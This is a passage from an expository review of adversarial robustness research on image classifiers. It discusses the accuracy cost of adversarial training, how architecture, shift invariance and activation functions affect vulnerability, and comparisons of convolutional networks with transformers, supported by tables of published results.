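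The agreement between the two limits is suggestive, but it rests on three raters who knew the project. The comparison also favours people, because the attack targeted only the network. There is firmer evidence that perturbations within a budget of 8/255 sometimes change what a CIFAR-10 image shows. If so, a network could get a perfect score on this benchmark only by keeping labels that people would reject. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem with digits at much larger budgets.

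Progress on the benchmark has been slow since that record. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard, published between 2018 and 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 had 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without giving an ordinary network's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel added that comparison. The table gives average accuracies and the average gaps, in percentage points, to the best ordinary model and to an ordinary model of the same architecture. The last column covers only the 90 robust models with an exact match.

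| Benchmark and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.01 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.71 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.88 | 8.52 |

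The last column is the better estimate of how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the best ordinary models also have better architectures. The estimate may still be too low, because some robust models were trained on additional data that the ordinary models they are compared with may not have had.

Larger networks lose less clean accuracy when trained to resist adversarial perturbations. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with TRADES at $\lambda = 18$, clean accuracy rose from 70.13% to 82.21% as width increased tenfold, and robust accuracy also rose. Part of the loss in small networks is therefore due to a shortage of capacity.

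Better training methods can also recover a little accuracy. *Generalist++* (2025) raised the clean accuracy of a robust ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 64.02% to 65.48% and its robust accuracy by 0.92 points. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 76% clean accuracy.

### What adversarial training does to the used signal

The linear classifier of Case B shows how adversarial training can change both the gradient and clean accuracy. In this case, $x_0$ and the 10,000 other coordinates all predict the class, but an attacker with a budget of 0.02 per coordinate can reverse the other coordinates. Any weight on them lowers the worst-case score, so the best robust classifier sets those weights to zero and uses only $x_0$.

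The input gradient now lies entirely along $x_0$, whereas before, the further coordinates accounted for four fifths of its squared length. If $x_0$ stood for a large visible shape and the further coordinates for faint texture, a picture of the gradient would change from something like noise to something like the shape.

The useful input signal shrinks as well. Suppose $x_0$ had the wrong sign in 5% of images. The original classifier would still label all of them correctly, because the further coordinates outweigh $x_0$, but the robust classifier would get them wrong. In Case A, where the further coordinates are always zero in natural images, adversarial training would remove the same weights without reducing accuracy. A loss of clean accuracy is therefore a sign that training has removed useful signal, although in real networks some of the loss comes from limited capacity.

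The images in Bartoldson and colleagues' human study are evidence that gradients become more object-like in real networks too. The attacks on their robust network followed its gradients, and some of the perturbations looked like recognisable objects. Most of the human raters chose the same wrong class as the network for 39% of the 727 invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which perturbations made for robust networks fooled people more easily than those made for ordinary networks. The perturbations made for ordinary networks fooled people only when they had little time to look.

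## Does a network's architecture decide which signal it uses and how easily it is fooled?

A network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and the operations they perform. Two networks with the same number of parameters may respond to different parts of an image if their architectures differ. Folz and colleagues compared four well-known ImageNet networks and reported that the ones that used more of the input signal were easier to fool.

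### Four networks under the same attack

The table gives each network's accuracy after an attack of one gradient-sign step, for three step sizes, and after ten steps of half a level each. Step sizes are in brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | One step, 0.5 levels | Share of clean accuracy kept | One step, 4 levels | One step, 16 levels | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
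| VGG-16 | 73.28% | 8.82% | 12% | 2.85% | 6.64% | 0.34% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.03% | 23.49% | 31% | 6.90% | 10.37% | 0.10% |
| AlexNet | 56.48% | 20.30% | 36% | 1.14% | 0.69% | 0.11% |
| Inception v3 | 76.86% | 32.58% | 42% | 20.04% | 25.09% | 0.50% |

At half a level, VGG-16 kept the smallest share of its accuracy and Inception v3 the largest. Palacio and colleagues had ranked the same networks by how much information their tuned reconstructions shared with the photographs. By that measure VGG-16 uses the most signal, followed by Inception v3, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. VGG-16 comes first in both orders, but Inception v3 uses the second most signal and was the hardest to fool. If $d$ is the difference between a network's two ranks, the rank correlation is

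$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{4 \times 15} = 0.4$$

Nine of the 24 possible orders of the four networks would match the signal order at least this well, so the comparison is very weak evidence of a link.

Parameter count correlates better with vulnerability. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) lists 138 million parameters for VGG-16, 60 million for AlexNet, 25.7 million for a later version of ResNet-50 and 23.9 million for Inception v3. The rank correlation between size and vulnerability is 0.8, so the larger networks tend to be easier to fool. But ResNet-50 and Inception v3 are nearly the same size, and swapping their size ranks lowers the correlation to 0.4.

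Four networks are too few to show whether signal, size or design determines how easily a network is fooled. They also differ in depth, filter size and input resolution, and only ResNet-50 has shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past it. A linear formula with three such properties and a constant could fit any four results exactly.

The ranking of the networks by vulnerability also changes with the step size. AlexNet did better than VGG-16 at half a level but worse at four. Inception v3's accuracy rose when the step grew from 4 levels to 16. An attacker allowed 16 levels could still use only 4, so the rise is not evidence of robustness; it means that a single large step is a poor attack on this network. Ten small steps reduced the accuracy of all four networks to below 1%. Folz and colleagues ran the attack that searches for the smallest successful change on only two of the bare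 networks. It needed a change of 0.81% of the image's $L_2$ length for Inception v3 and 0.75% for ResNet-50.

Su and colleagues attacked 18 ImageNet networks from seven architecture families. Smaller perturbations were generally enough to fool the more accurate networks. Networks of the same family were about equally robust, even though the Inception family ranges from 6.7 to 56.1 million parameters. A MobileNet with 1.4 million parameters was among the easiest to fool, which contradicts the pattern among the four networks. Su and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than size. Their evidence is broader, but it does not isolate the effect of architecture because networks of one family may have similar training.

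### Do attacks transfer to networks that use less signal?

Folz and colleagues also predicted that if the signal one network uses includes the signal another uses, perturbations made for the first should fool the second. VGG-16 should then be the best source of perturbations, because the other networks classify its reconstructions well.

The table shows each network's accuracy after a single step of two levels. Its source and target headings are again the reverse of those in the preprint's appendix.

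| Perturbation computed on | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 56.48% | 73.28% | 76.03% | 76.86% |
| AlexNet | 2.80% | 68.84% | 72.36% | 74.27% |
| VGG-16 | 54.38% | 2.74% | 65.24% | 69.89% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.16% | 59.18% | 8.00% | 68.06% |
| Inception v3 | 55.02% | 64.78% | 68.23% | 21.32% |

ResNet-50's perturbations did the most damage to each of the other three networks. They cut VGG-16's accuracy from 73.28% to 59.18%, while VGG-16's perturbations cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.03% to 65.24%. But VGG-16 failed on nearly all of the reconstructions tuned for ResNet-50, which suggests the opposite.

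VGG-16 may be an easier target, but ResNet-50's perturbations also did more damage than VGG-16's on Inception v3, and slightly more on AlexNet. With ten steps of two levels each, the gap on Inception v3 was wider. Its accuracy was 49.84% under ResNet-50's perturbations and 57.29% under VGG-16's.

AlexNet does fit the prediction, because it uses the least signal and its perturbations transferred worst. Across all four networks, the rank correlation between used signal and transfer is again 0.4.

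Su and colleagues tested all 306 ordered pairs of their 18 networks and found that perturbations made for the VGG family transferred well to every other network, while most others worked only within their own family. This agrees with the prediction about VGG-16, but Folz and colleagues found a different best source, so the best source may depend on the attack or on the particular trained networks. If transfer depends on how similarly two networks arrange their features, perturbations can transfer without one network's signal including the other's.

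### Directions that an architecture learns easily

A controlled experiment can give different architectures the same task and vary only where in the input the information lies. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, did this with artificial images of the form

$$x = \epsilon\, y\, v + w$$

where the label $y$ is 1 or $-1$, $v$ is a pattern of length 1, and $w$ is random noise perpendicular to $v$. A classifier that looks only along $v$ makes no errors, whichever pattern the researchers choose.

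Researchers trained versions of LeNet, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet on wave patterns of different frequencies, using 10,000 images for each frequency. All but LeNet fitted the training images almost perfectly, but they classified new images well only at certain frequencies. Even logistic regression did better than DenseNet.

Pooling layers, which combine neighbouring values and pass on fewer of them, were a major cause of these failures. After pooling, waves of different frequencies can become indistinguishable, so noise at one frequency can hide the signal at another. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues derived the best accuracy that any classifier could reach after pooling. If a layer averages neighbouring pairs of values and the noise has a standard deviation of $3\epsilon$, their formula gives a limit of 79% for a signal at a quarter of the highest frequency and 55% for one at three quarters. When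 they removed the pooling layers from the real networks, accuracy became roughly equal across frequencies. This change gave the networks more capacity, so excess capacity alone cannot explain the failures.

They define an architecture's neural anisotropy directions as a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how readily the network separates data along them. To find them without training, they draw many sets of random initial weights $\theta$ and average the products of the input gradients:

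$$C = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla_x f_\theta(x)\, \nabla_x f_\theta(x)^{\top}\big]$$

For a unit vector $v$, the number $v^{\top} C v$ is the average squared rate at which the output changes along $v$. The eigenvectors of $C$ are ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest, so an untrained network responds most strongly along the first ones. These directions differ between architectures, and their order does not simply run from low to high frequency. On the artificial task, accuracy fell steadily from the first directions to the last.

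The preference also affects what a network learns from real images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues added a faint pattern that revealed the class to every CIFAR-10 training image, then tested a ResNet-18 on images without it. When the pattern lay along the first directions, test accuracy was very low because the network had relied on the pattern and learned little else. When it lay along the last directions, the network learned the ordinary features almost as well as usual.

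In another test, they reversed the order of the directions in every image. This loses no information, and the networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly, but their test accuracy fell considerably. In the group's earlier experiment, swapping low and high frequencies lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by less than two percentage points. The signals an architecture favors therefore seem to depend on more than frequency.

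These experiments are good evidence that architecture influences which signal a network uses when several would fit the training data. They did not include adversarial attacks or transformers, and the theory mostly concerns correctly labeled data.

### Shift invariance

Convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position, and many then average the results over the whole image. Moving an object therefore has little effect on the output. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) showed that this shift invariance can make a network easier to fool.

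Take two grey images of $d$ pixels, one with a white dot and the other with a black dot in the same place. Grey has the value 0, white 1 and black $-1$. A linear classifier can look only at the dot's pixel, and an attacker must then change that pixel by 1 to reach the decision boundary. A shift-invariant linear classifier must give the same label wherever the dot appears, so it can separate the classes only by the sum of all pixels. An attacker can reach its boundary by lowering every pixel of the white-dot image by $1/d$, which has an $L_2$ length of

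$$\sqrt{d \times \frac{1}{d^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

At 28 by 28 pixels this is about 0.036 instead of 1, and the white dot looks unchanged.

This resembles Case A, because nearly all the attacked pixels have the same value in both training images. Here, though, the classifier responds to those pixels because its design gives every pixel the same weight, not because of leftover initial weights. Singla and colleagues proved a corresponding result for infinitely wide convolutional networks with one hidden layer, and a real network trained on the two images behaved nearly the same way.

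They then varied shift invariance in otherwise identical networks that classified handwritten digits. Each network had 1,000 filters as large as the image, and they padded the image by wrapping its edges around. With no padding the network was fully connected, and with the most padding it was almost completely shift-invariant. As padding increased, the share of images that kept their predicted label after a random shift rose from 18% to 98%, while adversarial robustness fell. Padding adds no parameters, so this is much stronger evidence about the effect of architecture than a comparison of unrelated networks.

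Larger networks showed a similar association between shift invariance and lower robustness. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet's prediction stayed the same after only 35% of shifts, compared with over 75% for several ResNets, and its accuracy fell more slowly as attacks grew stronger. AlexNet was also both the least shift-invariant and the most robust of the convolutional networks tested on ImageNet. However, it differs from those networks in other ways, including its lower clean accuracy.

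Shift invariance can make a network easier or harder to fool, depending on the data. In one artificial dataset, the images were random patterns perpendicular to one another, and fooling a shift-invariant network took an average $L_2$ change of 0.033, compared with 0.113 for a fully connected one. In another, the classes were waves of different frequencies, and the shift-invariant network was harder to fool (0.272 against 0.129). A shifted wave is still a combination of the same two waves, so shifting adds no new directions to the data. Singla and colleagues tentatively conclude that shift invariance makes a network easier to fool when the shifted images narrow the gap between the classes.

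### Convolutional networks and transformers

Vision transformers, which use attention to combine information from all the patches of an image, have no built-in shift invariance. Singla and colleagues found two vision transformers more robust than two ResNets and suggested that lower shift invariance might be the reason.

Other researchers disagreed about whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. According to *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022), some attribute transformers' greater robustness to their lower reliance on high frequencies or their stronger nonlinearity, while others find the two equally vulnerable. The paper also shows that measured vulnerability depends on the strength of the attack.

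*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compares ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size and almost identical clean accuracy. It notes that earlier studies had compared ResNet-50 with a transformer more than three times its size, trained in a different way. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S did slightly better than ResNet-50 at a tiny perturbation budget of 0.001 (22.1% against 17.8%), but both scored 0% at 4/255.

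After adversarial training, the transformer no longer seemed clearly better than ResNet-50 once Bai and colleagues changed ResNet-50's activation function. They replaced its ReLUs, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, with GELU, the smooth function that transformers normally use. The table gives results at a budget of 4/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.77% | 26.41% |
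| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.38% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.50% | 35.50% |

The whole gap therefore came from the activation function, not from attention. The activation function is also part of the architecture, so a minor design choice can matter more than the choice between convolution and attention.

Differences in training also explained the transformer's apparent advantage against an attack that pastes textured patches onto an image. The transformer kept 47.7% accuracy under this attack and ResNet-50 only 19.7%, but the transformer had trained on images altered in several ways, including with CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another. When ResNet-50 also trained with CutMix, its accuracy under the attack rose to 49.1%.

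Larger benchmarks did not settle the question. *RobustART* (2021) also matched training settings, but found transformers more robust to adversarial perturbations and less robust to natural noise. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, attribute such conflicts to different perturbation budgets. They tested 55 ImageNet models over a range of budgets and found that adversarial training worked much better on transformers. Swin, a transformer that processes an image at several scales, performed best.

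Newer convolutional networks have nearly closed this gap. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four adversarially trained networks on the same 1,000 ImageNet images at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Network | Type | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
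| ViT-B | Transformer | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are almost the same size and had similar training, and their scores differ by only 22 images. ConvNeXt-L scores more than 10 points higher than the smaller transformer. ResNet-101 is the smallest of the four and also had a shorter training schedule with a different optimiser, so its low score is weak evidence about convolution.

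Convolutional networks can even perform best when training data are scarce. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) adversarially fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks, with 5 to 90 million parameters, on six small datasets. A convolutional network had the best overall score on every dataset, and the best configuration across all six was a ConvNeXt trained with TRADES. Among the smallest networks, hybrids of convolution and attention did best. The scores combine performance on clean images, under ordinary corruptions and under several kinds of attack, so they do not measure adversarial robustness alone.

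The training method also affected the ranking. Convolutional and hybrid networks did better with TRADES than with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, while transformers did about equally well with either. A comparison using only one of these methods could therefore favour one type of architecture.

Two networks with similar robust accuracy can use different signals. Reznik and colleagues took pairs of their four networks and searched an image generator for pictures that the two networks confidently assigned to different classes. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. An individual's answer matched the other participants' majority choice about 86% of the time, so people mostly agreed on what the pictures showed.

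Each network matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of trials. The average has to be about 50%, because a person can agree with exactly one of the two networks in each pair. One architecture could still have matched people much more often than the others, but none did. The networks' confident disagreements show that these robust networks respond to different patterns. Architecture may not be the cause, since even two ResNet-18s with different random initializations can rely on different pixels.
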